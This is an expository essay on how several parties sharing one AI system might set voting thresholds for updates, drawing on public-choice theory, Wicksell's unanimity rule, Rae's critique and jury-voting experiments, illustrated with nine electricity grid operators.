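# Unanimity, vetoes and holdouts in the joint governance of a shared AI

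## A shared AI and the two costs of a voting rule

A jointly governed AI is a single AI system over which several independent parties share the right to decide the rules, weights or permissions. The parties may be states, companies, public agencies or research institutes. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds, so whoever can replace them can replace the system. An AI in use needs frequent changes, and before making any, the parties must settle how many of them have to approve a change.

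Economists have studied that question since the 1960s, mostly for legislatures and local governments, and their basic result is a trade-off. If everyone must agree, nobody can force a harmful change on the others, but agreement is slow, any party can demand something in return for its consent, and the system may stay the same long after circumstances have changed. Requiring only a few parties to agree makes change faster, but some changes then hurt the parties that voted against them.

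### Who shares an AI, and what they vote on

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative, a planned non-profit research lab with public and private backers. According to the French presidency's press release, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), private partners including Schwarz Digits and the chipmaker AMD have committed €800 million over five years, and the participating countries plan to add 100 million hours of processor time a year. Operations are expected to start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. The stated reason for pooling resources is that no single country or company in Europe could assemble the computing power, money and talent alone. That dependence also gives each large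 contributor a good deal of leverage over the others.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research group Forethought, contains a far more ambitious design. It is a draft treaty for an international body that would build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The body would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Its template is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation of the 1960s. Forethought had already proposed Intelsat as a precedent in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*.

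Smaller groups can share an AI without a treaty. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) describes a system in which separate organisations each contribute a model to a common pool and can later attach conditions to their part or withdraw it. The researchers assembled and ran the test systems themselves, so shared governance is still only a possibility that the technique allows. Other papers address the voting itself. *Resourced Authority* (2026) models an AI agent that receives its computing budget only once enough backers have approved, and *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) reports trials of several voting rules on one shared model.

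Suppose nine national electricity grid operators share one AI that watches their networks for intruders. An *update* is any change to the AI, such as new weights that catch more attacks, a new behavioural rule about which data it may pass from one operator to another, a new permission to disconnect equipment by itself, or a security fix. Every operator would probably welcome a security fix, but an AI allowed to disconnect equipment by itself could black out a city in the one country whose grid has an unusual layout.

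The *threshold*, written k of N, means that k of the N parties must approve an update. For the grid operators, five of nine is a simple majority, six, seven or eight of nine is a *qualified majority*, and nine of nine is the *unanimity rule*, which gives every party a veto. The operators also need a threshold for changing the governing rules, including the voting rule itself. This *amendment threshold* can differ from the one for ordinary updates.

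The *status quo* is the AI's current configuration. The *fallback* is what the AI does if the operators agree on no update. The two are often the same, but the operators could have agreed beforehand that the AI enters a restricted mode, or shuts down, until they settle. *Gridlock* occurs when no update can pass although many parties want one. One cause is a *holdout*, a party that would gain from an update but withholds its consent to extract a payment for agreeing. An operator that votes no because the update would damage its network is not a holdout, but its partners may have trouble telling the difference, since a holdout will also say that the update hurts it.

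Writing a threshold as k of N assumes that each party has one vote, but in Forethought's design votes follow ownership. The United States has 52 per cent and the other eight founders together have 15 per cent. Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States can supply alone. Major decisions, such as changing the principles that the AI must follow or releasing its weights, need two-thirds of the votes. The United States can veto these, since everyone else combined holds at most 48 per cent. Forethought also requires six of the nine founding members to agree to major decisions, but the draft treaty text at the end of the same document omits this condition. Under the draft text, the United States could pass a major decision with the support of enough smaller shareholders, even if fewer than six founders agreed.

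### Choosing a rule before knowing which side one will be on

The standard theory comes from *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. The book's core chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, is about a single person who has to pick a group's voting rule for a whole class of decisions before any of them has come up.

The argument depends on this person being unable to predict whether they will be in the winning or the losing coalition on any particular issue, so they assume they will sometimes be in each. They have no reason to choose a rule that favours some faction, because they cannot tell whether that faction will be theirs. Self-interest therefore leads them to the rule that works best for a randomly placed member of the group. Buchanan and Tullock compare the situation to players discussing the rules of a game before they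 play it, when each would like to win but nobody yet knows which rule will help whom.

This is why Buchanan and Tullock think that people can agree unanimously on rules even where they could never agree unanimously on the decisions made under them. Essential Scholars (2023), an introduction to Buchanan's thought, describes the resulting two-level scheme. Everyone consents to the constitution, including the conditions under which later choices may pass with less than full consent. For the grid operators, the amendment threshold is nine of nine and the ordinary threshold is lower. Choosing a rule for choosing rules requires yet another rule. Buchanan and Tullock admit this regress and simply assume unanimity at the top level.

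Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning requires parties who meet as rough equals, with no obvious basis for permanent coalitions. They say that it has little relevance for a sharply divided society in which one side is clearly stronger. Nine grid operators of similar size might satisfy the condition. The United States in Forethought's design would not, because it knows that it will be on the winning side of every simple-majority vote. Most real consortia will probably fall between these cases. Their members can't predict what updates a shared AI will need in three years, so they have the uncertainty that the theory requires. But they can already see who owns the data centres, and that will shape which rule each of them proposes.

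### The external cost

The first of the two costs is the *external cost*, the harm that a party expects from collective decisions taken against its interest. Buchanan and Tullock define it as the present value of all the costs that others' actions will impose on the individual over the whole series of decisions. They treat it as a function of how many members must agree, written here as C(k).

They start at the far left of the curve, where k = 1 and any single member may order action in the name of the whole group. Their example is a town that repairs any street on any resident's request and pays for the work out of a common property tax. Each resident weighs the full benefit of a smooth street against a small share of the bill, so everyone asks for too much and the town spends far more on roads than its residents would want. An AI's shared computing budget would create the same problem.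 Suppose a retraining run costs 90, split equally among nine parties, and is worth 30 to one of them and nothing to the rest. That party orders the run because it pays 10 and gains 30, but the group as a whole is 60 worse off.

Buchanan and Tullock distinguish this "any person" rule from dictatorship, in which one identified individual decides everything. A dictator imposes only the decisions that suit him, while under the any-person rule every member can do the same, so Buchanan and Tullock expect the average member to fare worse than under a dictator. For a shared AI, the comparison is between nine parties that can each alter the system at will and one lead party that administers it for all nine. By this argument, a party that expects to be among the governed is safer with a single lead party, though that arrangement has obvious dangers.

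C(k) falls as k rises, because the more members must agree, the fewer decisions will go against any given member. It reaches zero only at k = N. The follow-up chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, explains why with the case of several owners drilling into one underground oil pool. Each owner's pumping hurts the others, so each has reason to want a collective limit. But if a majority sets the quotas, the limit that suits the majority will not suit an owner with more modern equipment than the rest. That owner supported collective control and still bears the cost of a decision it opposed. A party must expect some cost as long as it could be outvoted on some future question, and only its own veto rules that out.

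The external cost of zero at unanimity covers only harm from decisions that the group takes. An operator is also harmed if its grid suffers because the shared AI is two years out of date and its partners refuse to replace it. The operator's veto cannot prevent this loss, which the theory counts as a decision-making cost.

### The decision cost

The *decision cost*, D(k), is the time, effort and lost opportunities that a party expects from the process of reaching agreement. Lost opportunities matter most for an AI that needs maintenance. Buchanan and Tullock say explicitly that D should include the value of bargains the group never strikes, so the full value of a beneficial update counts toward D if negotiations over it fail. *James Buchanan was committed to basic democratic values* (2017), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, describes the same trade-off in plainer language.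 Easier rules save effort, and they also make it less likely that opponents can block something one wants.

D(k) rises with k, and Buchanan and Tullock expect it to rise faster and faster because members become harder to replace. At low thresholds, a member who asks for too much in return for a vote loses out, because the proposer turns to somebody else. Near unanimity, the proposer has nobody else to turn to and needs each party's consent. With nine parties, a proposer who needs five of the other eight can assemble 56 different coalitions. One who needs seven can assemble eight, and one who needs all eight can assemble only one.

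Size explains only part of the steepness, and a third chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, separates its effect from that of unanimity. Compare a group of five in which all must agree with a group of nine in which any five are enough. Both need five signatures, but the expected cost is lower in the second group. In the first group, any member can block the decision. In the second, the other four can replace anyone who becomes unreasonable, and because people know this, they become unreasonable less often. This difference disappears only when the threshold reaches the full membership, which is why *The Costs of Decision-Making* draws D(k) dropping sharply as soon as the rule requires even slightly less than unanimity.

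Their practical example is a zoning rule in some American towns, under which a change in the permitted use of a plot fails if 20 per cent of the neighbouring owners object. The proposer needs the spoken or silent consent of 80 per cent. A stubborn owner who is offered compensation will hesitate to refuse it, because the owner would get nothing if too few neighbours joined the protest. If the rule required 100 per cent, the same owner could hold out for the entire gain from the project.

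Buchanan and Tullock derived the steep end of D(k) from the assumption that people bargain in their own interest, and appealed to everyone's experience of committees to support it. They did not measure any of this. The steepness is plausible, and most of the case against unanimity depends on it, so it matters a great deal whether real parties bargain that way.

### Where the sum is lowest

The chooser adds the two curves and takes the threshold at which C(k) + D(k) is smallest. Suppose there are nine parties. Let the external cost be C(k) = 10(9 − k), so that each further approval required saves a party 10 units of expected harm. Let the decision cost be D(k) = 2^(k − 2), so that each further approval required doubles the cost of reaching agreement. The numbers are illustrative and the units arbitrary, since nobody has estimated either curve for a shared AI.

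| Threshold k of 9 | External cost C(k) | Decision cost D(k) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0.5 | 80.5 |
| 2 | 70 | 1 | 71 |
| 3 | 60 | 2 | 62 |
| 4 | 50 | 4 | 54 |
| 5 | 40 | 8 | 48 |
| 6 | 30 | 16 | 46 |
| 7 | 20 | 32 | 52 |
| 8 | 10 | 64 | 74 |
| 9 | 0 | 128 | 128 |

Six of nine is best, at 46. One can see why by taking a step at a time. Going from five to six saves 10 in external cost and adds 8 in decision cost, which is worth it. Going from six to seven saves another 10 and adds 16, which is not. (Forethought also arrives at six of nine founding members for its major decisions. That is a coincidence, since the numbers in the table are invented.)

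A group that chose a threshold of five or seven instead of the best one would add only 2 or 6 units, respectively, to the total cost. Under unanimity, the total cost is nearly three times the minimum. It is also higher than under a rule that lets any single party change the AI at will, which few people would defend. That last comparison depends heavily on the doubling in D(k) and may not hold in general.

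The best rule in this example depends on the assumed harms and decision costs. Let s be the amount by which each further approval reduces expected harm. With the decision costs in the table, simple majority is best if s is between 4 and 8, six of nine is best if s is between 8 and 16, and unanimity is best only if s is above 64, more than six times the figure in the table. So if the operators thought that a wrongly granted permission to disconnect equipment could do them ten times the damage assumed above, a veto for everyone would be the best rule for that kind of update, even though decision costs double at every step. If s stays at 10 and all decision costs fall by the same proportion, unanimity becomes the best rule once they are below about 16 per cent of the values in the table.

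The calculation should also include each party's cost of doing without the joint arrangement, which discussions of voting rules often omit. Suppose an operator expects a cost of 60 from running its own separate AI. Sharing is then worthwhile only for thresholds of four to seven, where the total cost is below 60. Under unanimity, this operator would rather not share. Buchanan and Tullock make the same point with a diagram in which collective action is worthwhile only for a band of rules in the middle. For them, the choice of a rule cannot be separated from the choice of whether to act together.

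### Simple majority has no special place

Five of nine ranks second in the table, and slightly different numbers would have put it first or fourth. Buchanan and Tullock thought the most significant implication of their analysis was that a simple majority has no special status. Unanimity is special because it is the only rule under which the external cost vanishes. Every other threshold is just a point on a curve, and they saw no reason to prefer 51 per cent to 49. They wrote that anyone who thinks simple majority is unique must show that one of the two curves has a sharp kink at the midpoint, and they doubted that anyone could.

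Dennis Mueller, an economist of voting, later argued for such a kink, as Hai-Trieu Nguyen notes in a critical review of the model, *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (2024). The usual reasoning is that decision costs jump as soon as the threshold drops below half, because separate groups can then reverse each other's decisions. If four of nine operators can pass an update, four can install it on Monday and four others can remove it on Tuesday, all within the rules. If five are needed, this cannot happen unless somebody changes their mind, because any two groups of five share at least one member.

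This seems a strong consideration for a shared AI, because a system that flips between two configurations may be worse than either of them. It is a reason for a group of nine to require at least five votes, but it doesn't help the group decide whether to require more.

### When the minimum lies at an end point

In the table, the best rule lies well between the extremes because of the shapes of the curves, which are an assumption, as Nguyen points out. Buchanan and Tullock usually draw both curves as convex, with the external cost falling steeply at first and then levelling off, and the decision cost starting flat and then climbing. The sum of two strictly convex curves is also strictly convex and has a single lowest point, which lies between the extremes for the shapes they draw. If both curves are concave, bulging upwards, so is their sum, and its lowest point is always at one end or the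 other, which economists call a corner solution. If one curve is convex and the other concave, the sum can take almost any shape.

There are decent reasons to expect a concave external-cost curve for some updates. Buchanan and Tullock describe such a curve for decisions that redefine property rights, where the expected damage stays high under nearly every rule and drops only when the threshold comes close to unanimity. Suppose a proposed update would give the shared AI control over physical equipment and could ruin whichever party objects to it. The one outvoted party faces the same disaster whether the rule is five or eight of nine. As a rough version, let C(k) be 200 for every threshold up to eight and zero at nine, and leave D(k) as before. The total cost now exceeds 200 at every threshold below unanimity and is 128 at unanimity, which is the best rule by a wide margin. But if running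 separate systems costs each party only 100, that is less than the total under unanimity, and the parties do better to keep that function out of joint control.

Each further approval can also add less to decision costs than the one before. Nguyen suggests a spillover between votes, in which people resist a proposal that has few supporters and accept it more readily once many others have. Something similar could happen among the governors of an AI, if the eighth operator is content to rely on the safety tests that the first seven have run. This conflicts with the idea that the last signatory is the hardest to win over. Approvals probably get easier to obtain where the parties mainly lack information, and harder where they mainly want a better deal.

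Two details in Nguyen's account call for caution. Nguyen uses the left-hand corner of the curve, where nobody's agreement is necessary, to represent private choice, with each party going its own way. In the original model, the left end means that any one party may act for everybody, which Buchanan and Tullock considered much worse than private choice. For a shared AI, private choice would mean nine separate systems, while the original model's left end would mean a single system that any party could rewrite. Nguyen's real-world example of the unanimity corner is voting in communist parties, where nearly every motion passes without dissent. But those votes were unanimous because dissent was dangerous, so they provide little evidence about a rule meant to protect dissenters.

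The article also covers ties, in which each further approval adds exactly as much to the cost of getting agreement as it removes in harm. The total cost is then the same at every threshold, so all thresholds are equally good. Exact ties will be rare, but near-ties like the one between five and six of nine should be common. Since cost can't decide these cases, the parties will have to choose on other grounds or bargain over the rule itself.

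Both curves depend on who the parties are and whether they can leave. Members who differ a lot fear each other's decisions more, which raises C(k). They also understand each other less well and bargain harder, which raises D(k). *The Costs of Decision-Making* concludes that a mixed group should do fewer things collectively, because it will insist on near-unanimity but agreement will take too much time and effort. The right to leave lowers both curves. A party that can take its contribution elsewhere will tolerate only so much harm before it goes, and its partners have less reason to bargain hard over terms. How easily a party can withdraw its contribution from a shared AI depends on how the system is built. An owner can take back a model it contributed as a separate module, but data used to train a single large model is much harder to withdraw.

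### Three positions and what divides them

People who accept this whole framework can still end up in three different places.

Some will want unanimity for every decision. They can cite Buchanan and Tullock, who treat general consent as the norm and majority rule as at best one practical expedient among many, made necessary by the cost of reaching agreement. They can also argue that if a bad update to a powerful AI could do severe and lasting damage to a party that opposed it, this external cost far outweighs the cost of reaching agreement, so slow decisions are acceptable.

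Others favour a lower threshold, perhaps six of nine or a bare majority. They expect the steep part of D(k) to be real and the costs there to be high, and they point out that the AI keeps acting while its owners negotiate. *The Calculus of Consent* drew a similar complaint from some early reviewers, who, according to the foreword to Econlib's online edition, said the book's emphasis on unanimity would serve to maintain the status quo.

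A third group would vary the threshold by type of change. They argue that a security fix and a new permission to act in the physical world have different cost curves, and so different best rules. Buchanan and Tullock thought it obvious that no single rule would suit all collective decisions.

Much of the disagreement between these positions is about facts: how much harm outvoted parties suffer, whether the group can undo it, and whether parties with a veto hold out for payment or mostly sign when an update is good for them. An update that the parties can roll back within an hour has a low external cost under any rule. If parties with a veto mostly sign, D(k) is far flatter than the table assumes and unanimity has a low decision cost.

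The decision cost of a voting rule depends on the threshold, on how fast the shared AI goes out of date, and on what the AI does while the parties decide. A six-month delay does less harm if the system keeps working safely than if it has a known security hole. Giving each kind of update its own threshold would require sorting updates reliably, and it is unclear whether anyone can do that. New weights arrive as billions of numbers, which are hard to classify by inspection, and if security fixes need fewer votes, a party has an incentive to describe its proposal as one.

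## The case for requiring everyone's consent

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell argued in 1896 for giving every party a veto over taxes. *The Calculus of Consent*, by Buchanan and Tullock, later built on his work.

### Wicksell's rule for taxes

Wicksell treated a tax as a price to decide when a state may justly make people pay for something. Shoppers don't pay more for a thing than they think it is worth, and Wicksell wanted public finance to meet the same standard, as Thomas explains in *Knut Wicksell* (2023). Parliaments usually vote on spending and taxes separately, so members never have to compare what a project gives them with what it costs them. Wicksell proposed that every new expenditure come with a plan for who would pay, and that the package pass only with unanimous or almost unanimous approval.

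If a project is worth more than it costs, some way of splitting the cost will leave everyone better off, so everyone can approve it. Wicksell held that if nobody can find such a split, this proves the project is not worth the sacrifice, and that nothing else could prove it. The retraining run described earlier would fail this test because it costs 90 and the nine parties together value it at 30, so any split would leave at least one of them worse off.

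In the English translation of his essay, *A New Principle of Just Taxation* (1958), Wicksell describes requiring unanimity more as a method for achieving whatever justice is attainable than as a new principle. He meant it to protect people with little power. Blankart points out in *Was Knut Wicksell a conservative or a radical?* (1998) that Wicksell wanted unanimity together with a general right to vote and proportional representation, which would have shifted taxes from the poor to the rich.

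He also expected the state to do more under his rule. Thomas quotes his prediction that much of the bitter opposition to useful public institutions would disappear once people knew they would never have to carry a larger share of the cost than they had accepted. Likewise, an operator that cannot be outvoted may be willing to hand over to a shared AI functions that it would otherwise keep to itself. Buchanan and Tullock, however, conclude that a mixed group should do fewer things together. Which effect is larger probably depends on how hard agreement is to reach.

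*The Impossible Unanimity* (Filoso, 2026) reports that Wicksell settled for very large majorities, such as three-quarters or seven-eighths, rather than unanimity, because a single refusal could block what nearly everyone wanted and would invite blackmail. For nine parties, that means seven or eight approvals. He also thought that consent produces justice only if the starting distribution is just, and called it absurd to speak of a just part of an unjust whole. But under unanimity, anyone who benefits from an unfair starting point can veto its correction. Critics therefore charge that the rule privileges whatever is already in place.

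### Agreement as evidence

Buchanan, who translated part of Wicksell's essay into English, defended the rule by arguing that not even an expert can add up everyone's gains and losses from a change to see whether the total is positive. In his view, only the person affected knows what the change is worth to them, and nobody can weigh one person's gain against another's loss. *Politics as Exchange*, a Fraser Institute chapter on his thought, concludes that the only way to find out whether a policy is in everyone's interest is to see whether everyone approves it.

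Economists call a change a *Pareto improvement* if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. In chapter 7 of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock suggest that an expert should present a proposal as a hypothesis that it is a Pareto improvement. A vote then tests the hypothesis, with unanimous agreement supporting it and failure to agree counting against it.

Under majority rule, once five of nine operators support an update, its proposer has no reason to look for terms that the other four would accept, so nobody learns whether such terms exist. For example, an engineer may be able to show that new weights catch more attacks on average, but perhaps only one operator knows that they would make its older control equipment unreliable. The others can adopt the weights without finding out how much that matters.

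Someone can accept that only full agreement proves a change is an improvement and still choose a lower threshold, because reaching full agreement takes time and effort. Buchanan and Tullock warn against confusing this test of improvement with the claim that a group should decide everything unanimously.

### What compensation does

Suppose an update would give six operators 10 each and cost the other three 8 each, for a net gain of 36 across the group. Under simple majority, the six pass the update without compensating the other three. Under unanimity, they need the three to consent. If each of the six pays 4, that raises 24, which exactly covers the three operators' losses, so all nine can accept. The six keep 6 each, and the three break even. If the six paid 5 each instead, they would keep 5 each and the three would each come out 2 ahead.

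If the three would instead lose 25 each, their total loss would be 75 and the update would make the group 15 worse off. A majority vote would still pass it, because six members support it. Under unanimity it would fail, because even the six members' entire gain of 60 would not cover the losses. Unanimity with payments therefore passes the first update and stops the second, without requiring an outsider to estimate anyone's losses.

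This is what Buchanan and Tullock mean when they call the unanimity test identical to the compensation test. A weaker test used in economics requires only that the winners *could* compensate the losers. The first update passes that weaker test even if the six keep all the money, but if the losers have a veto, the six must pay them to get the update approved.

Parties can also pay each other under majority rule, but then the losers have to pay. In the second example, the three could offer two of the six slightly more than 10 each to vote no. This would cost the three about 20 and save them 75, but the others would also learn that they can earn money by proposing harmful updates.

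Who pays whom under unanimity depends on the starting point. In Buchanan and Tullock's example, a factory's smoke damages nearby homes. Everyone could agree to tax the homeowners and subsidise the factory's owners to install a smoke-abatement machine. The victims pay because the factory is already smoking. Similarly, if the operators' AI were already passing one operator's confidential data to the rest, that operator might have to pay for a fix.

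### Payment in a shared AI

The six operators could compensate the other three by giving up some of their own hours on the shared processors, letting them use a new version first, or passing on part of the income from licensing the system. Computing time is probably the easiest to use, because the parties can measure it and divide it finely.

Supporters of a change can also offer those who would lose from it another rule instead of money. The Fraser Institute gives the example of industries that would lose from a ban on protective tariffs and might accept it in return for a limit on corporate taxes. An operator that fears letting the AI disconnect equipment by itself might agree if the update exempted its grid or required a human engineer's approval there. Either change could cost less than compensating the operator, since it removes the harm.

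Compensation can't make up for some losses. A government may refuse to grant a permission that could black out its capital, however much computing time it is offered, and a public agency may have no legal power to sell its citizens' privacy. Timing is also a problem, because an update takes effect at once while a share of revenue arrives over years. The losing party has to trust that the others will keep paying after they have got what they wanted.

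Payment can also fail because only the losing party knows how much it stands to lose. Suppose the supporters of an update would gain 60 in total, and a single objector would lose either 10 or 50, with equal probability. An offer of 50 always succeeds and leaves the supporters with 10. An offer of 10 succeeds half the time and leaves them with 50 when it does, an average of 25. They will therefore offer 10, and half the time a worthwhile update will fail. A better bargaining procedure may help in a particular case, but Filoso cites a theorem by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showing that when each of two parties knows only its own valuation, no voluntary procedure can in general complete every worthwhile trade without outside money.

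This considerably weakens Wicksell's inference. Free agreement among nine parties is good evidence that an update helps them all or at least harms none of them, but they may fail to agree because the update is bad or because they have misjudged one another's losses.

### Joining only with a veto

Each party has to decide whether to join before any of these votes take place. Bouton (2015), in *What's the optimal voting rule in systems with a veto power?*, treats the veto in many international organisations as a condition of membership, because countries would stay out if they couldn't fully protect their interests. Such an organisation would never form under majority rule, so there is no point in comparing that rule with unanimity.

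A shared AI gives its members unusual reasons for this kind of caution. A system that guards nine electricity grids will know where each of them is weak. If five operators can change what it does with that knowledge, the other four depend on their goodwill. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* reports that a majority in its trials passed an edit that harmed one party. Suppose an operator gains 20 a year from membership and would lose 1,000 if the AI were turned against it. The operator should stay out of a majority-run system if it thinks the yearly chance of that is above 2 per cent. If it has a veto over every change of use, it can join and accept considerable delay.

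Maggi and Morelli (2003) give a different reason for unanimity in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*. Nobody can force a sovereign state to carry out a decision it voted against. In their model, a joint action works only if every member takes part. In a two-member example, the action is worth 1 to each member and costs 0.5 to a member that favours it and 1.2 to one that opposes it. When the two disagree, acting still benefits the pair overall, since one gains 0.5 and the other loses 0.2. But the member that loses will take part only for the sake of future cooperation.

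Suppose each member is equally likely to favour or oppose any future action, independently of the other. Cooperation is then worth an average of 0.2 per round to each, and the loser complies only if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. If the members are less patient than that, the loser will not comply with majority decisions, and the best rule never requires a member to act against its own interest. Maggi and Morelli find that payments between members make majority rule workable in more cases, though not all.

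How well this carries over to AI depends on where the system runs. If each operator installs updates on its own machines, an outvoted operator can keep the old version. But if the AI runs in a single data centre, the majority's decision takes effect whether or not the outvoted operator cooperates. That operator then has no way left to protect itself, so it has more reason to insist on a veto beforehand.

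Consent can also support rules other than a universal veto. *Buchanan's Communitarian Contractarianism*, an essay from Liberty Matters, objects that Buchanan and Tullock start by forbidding everything that the whole group has not approved. One could instead start by letting any members who agree on something go ahead by themselves. Six operators could then run an updated copy while the other three kept the old one. This is attractive if the copies don't affect each other, but it wouldn't reassure an operator worried about what the six will do with a more capable AI.

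### Whether vetoes filter out bad updates

So far, we have assumed that each party knows whether an update would help or harm it. Often the parties will all want a safe system but won't know whether a given update is safe. Requiring everyone's consent can then make a harmful update more likely to pass, even though any party could block it. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed in *Convicting the Innocent* that a unanimity requirement can raise a jury's chance of convicting an innocent defendant if jurors vote strategically.

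Suppose nine parties are considering an update that is equally likely to be safe or harmful. Each party privately runs a test that gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time, and they vote without comparing results. If everyone voted according to their own test, a harmful update would pass under unanimity only if all nine tests were wrong, which happens about once in 50,000 cases. A safe update would be blocked 96 per cent of the time, because one false alarm is enough.

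The vote of a party whose test came out badly matters only if the other eight approve, since otherwise the update fails anyway. If those eight are following their tests, there are eight good results against one bad one, so the odds are about 377 to 1 that the update is safe, and the party should approve it. But if every party reasoned this way, all nine would approve everything and their votes would carry no information. In the equilibrium, a party with a bad result approves about 77 per cent of the time, the rate at which approving and vetoing are equally good for it.

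At that rate, a harmful update passes 20 per cent of the time. Under simple majority, the parties do best by following their own tests, and a harmful update passes 10 per cent of the time. The table shows the results for this group and two smaller ones.

| Parties | Harmful update passes, unanimity | Safe update fails, unanimity | Either error, simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 50% | 22% |
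| 5 | 18% | 49% | 16% |
| 9 | 20% | 48% | 10% |

Unanimity lets through fewer harmful updates than majority rule when there are three parties, but more when there are five or nine. In all three cases, it blocks about half of the safe updates.

Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, tested the nine-party case with participants in Bonn, using coloured balls in place of tests. Under unanimity, the groups chose wrongly 38 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the theory predicts. Participants with a bad signal vetoed 47 per cent of the time, about twice the predicted rate, so the groups rarely approved an option when most of their signals were against it. Unlike the errors the theory predicts, most of the groups' errors came from somebody blocking a good option. In this experiment, then, vetoes filtered out bad changes but also blocked many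 good ones.

Unanimity does better when a single warning is strong enough evidence to reject a change. In a second version of the experiment, the signal gave a warning 1 per cent of the time if the change was good and 30 per cent of the time if it was bad. With one warning and eight clean results, the odds were therefore nearly two to one that the change was bad. Groups chose wrongly 10 per cent of the time under unanimity and 29 per cent under majority rule. Some AI safety tests are probably like this. If one operator finds a working attack on the new version, eight clean test reports do little to show that it is safe.

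### Talking before the vote

The governors of a shared AI would normally talk before voting, which changes the theory a good deal. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* showed that if jurors want the same outcome and can compare their evidence before voting, they can reach the best decision under either rule. But the parties may not be able to speak freely. Bouton notes that governments may hold relevant information that is classified, and an operator might be just as reluctant to describe its own grid's weaknesses.

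*A rationale for unanimity in committees* (Breitmoser and Valasek, 2017) describes a setting in which unanimity works better than majority rule. The members all want the group to make the right decision, but each also has a personal stake in how they vote. An operator's delegate, for example, may want to avoid blame for approving an update that later goes wrong. Under majority rule, the delegate can assure everyone that the tests look fine, vote no, and hope that the others pass the update. This doesn't work under unanimity, because the update needs the delegate's own approval.

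In Breitmoser and Valasek's laboratory experiment, between 20 and 26 per cent of participants used this kind of strategy under majority rule, and almost none did under unanimity. Groups deciding by unanimity were more truthful and made better decisions. Chan and colleagues, cited by Breitmoser and Valasek, find that unanimity also lets more patient members keep a discussion going when others would end it too early.

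### A majority with an optional veto

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's problem arises because unanimity gives each party only two choices, so a party can't register a mildly worrying test result without blocking the update. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, propose a third choice. Each party may approve, vote against or veto, and the update passes if a majority approves and nobody vetoes.

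In the nine-party example, each party can now follow its own test and keep the veto in reserve. The predicted error rate falls from 34 per cent under unanimity to 10 per cent, the same as under simple majority. In the Bonn experiment, the error rate was 13 per cent with the optional veto, 38 per cent under unanimity and 12 per cent under majority rule. Participants used the veto in fewer than 2 per cent of their votes. When a single warning was decisive, the optional veto led to errors 13 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different from unanimity and far better than majority rule. Bouton and colleagues prove that majority rule with a veto is at least as good for everyone as the usual unanimous rules, and better in many cases.

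The European Union already uses something similar in foreign policy. When its leaders must decide unanimously, an abstention usually counts as consent. But Bouton explains that since the 1997 Treaty of Amsterdam, a foreign-policy proposal also fails if more than a third of the member states formally abstain. A government can therefore express doubt without single-handedly blocking the decision.

Despite the title of their article, Bouton and colleagues keep the main protection that defenders of unanimity want, since every party can still block an update that would harm it or refuse until the others compensate it. For the nine operators, the change would have few drawbacks and would probably save many good updates. But it helps only when the parties have information to pool. If each operator already knows whether it gains or loses, the optional veto gives the same results as ordinary unanimity,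 and an operator that wants payment for its consent can hold out just as easily.

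## The case that unanimity favours whatever is already in place

An operator can use its veto to block an update it opposes, but not to get an update it needs. Suppose eight of the nine grid operators want to close a security hole in their shared AI, and the ninth refuses because the fix would slow down its control software. The other eight then keep running an AI with a known hole, which none of them agreed to and their vetoes can't prevent.

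### Doing nothing as a decision

Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, argues that no voting rule can guarantee that people will live only under decisions they accept. If one operator of a shared AI wants a fix and another does not, the AI must still run either with the fix or without it, so one of them must live with a configuration it rejected. Under unanimity, that is always the operator that wanted the change. Rae cites the political scientists Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom for the underlying principle that a government chooses a policy as much by doing nothing as by acting.

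Buchanan and Tullock counted this kind of loss as a decision cost. The eight operators suffer the same damage whatever it is called, but the classification matters for the theory. If the ninth operator's refusal counts as a decision, unanimity no longer reduces the external cost to zero and is no longer a special case among voting rules.

In Rae's extreme example, a strict consent rule lets a person refuse to give up a twenty-seventh fur coat while somebody else's sick child goes unfed. Rae argues that relaxing the rule to eight of nine still fails to meet the ideal of consent, because eight parties can then overrule the ninth, which he considers no different in kind from simple majority rule.

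Rae also rejects the argument about factory smoke described earlier. Buchanan and Tullock claimed that if no compensation scheme could win everyone's consent, even when organising one cost nothing, the harm was only apparent. Rae calls this analytically incorrect. The claim fails if, for example, the smoke does 30 of damage and a filter costs 50. The residents will not pay for the filter, but the smoke still harms them.

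Rae makes an exception for groups in which any member's departure would end the venture, such as a cartel or an alliance between rough equals. Each member of such a group has a veto in practice, whatever the voting rule. States are different because they can suppress dissent, tolerate a little of it, or replace people who stop cooperating. A shared AI could resemble either case. If one operator owns the only data centre able to run the system, it can block any update by threatening to switch the system off, even under a lower voting threshold. An operator that contributes a ninth of the money is much easier to replace.

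Flater (2024) writes in *Measuring social consensus* that when a group defines consensus as unanimity, "a defender of the status quo has the power of a dictator". This exaggerates a little, since a dictator can also order changes, but the power to block changes is enough for someone who wants to keep things as they are.

### The chance of being on the losing side

If missing a good update can hurt as much as suffering a bad one, a party choosing a rule in advance might want to get its way as often as possible. It loses when an update it supports fails or one it opposes passes. Rae had identified simple majority as the threshold that makes this least likely for a typical member, and Taylor (1969) supplied the proof in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*.

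A party loses a vote on an update when the result is the opposite of what it voted for. Under simple majority the losers are always the smaller group, while under any other threshold they are sometimes the larger one. If eight operators want an update and one opposes it, the update fails under unanimity, which leaves eight losers instead of one.

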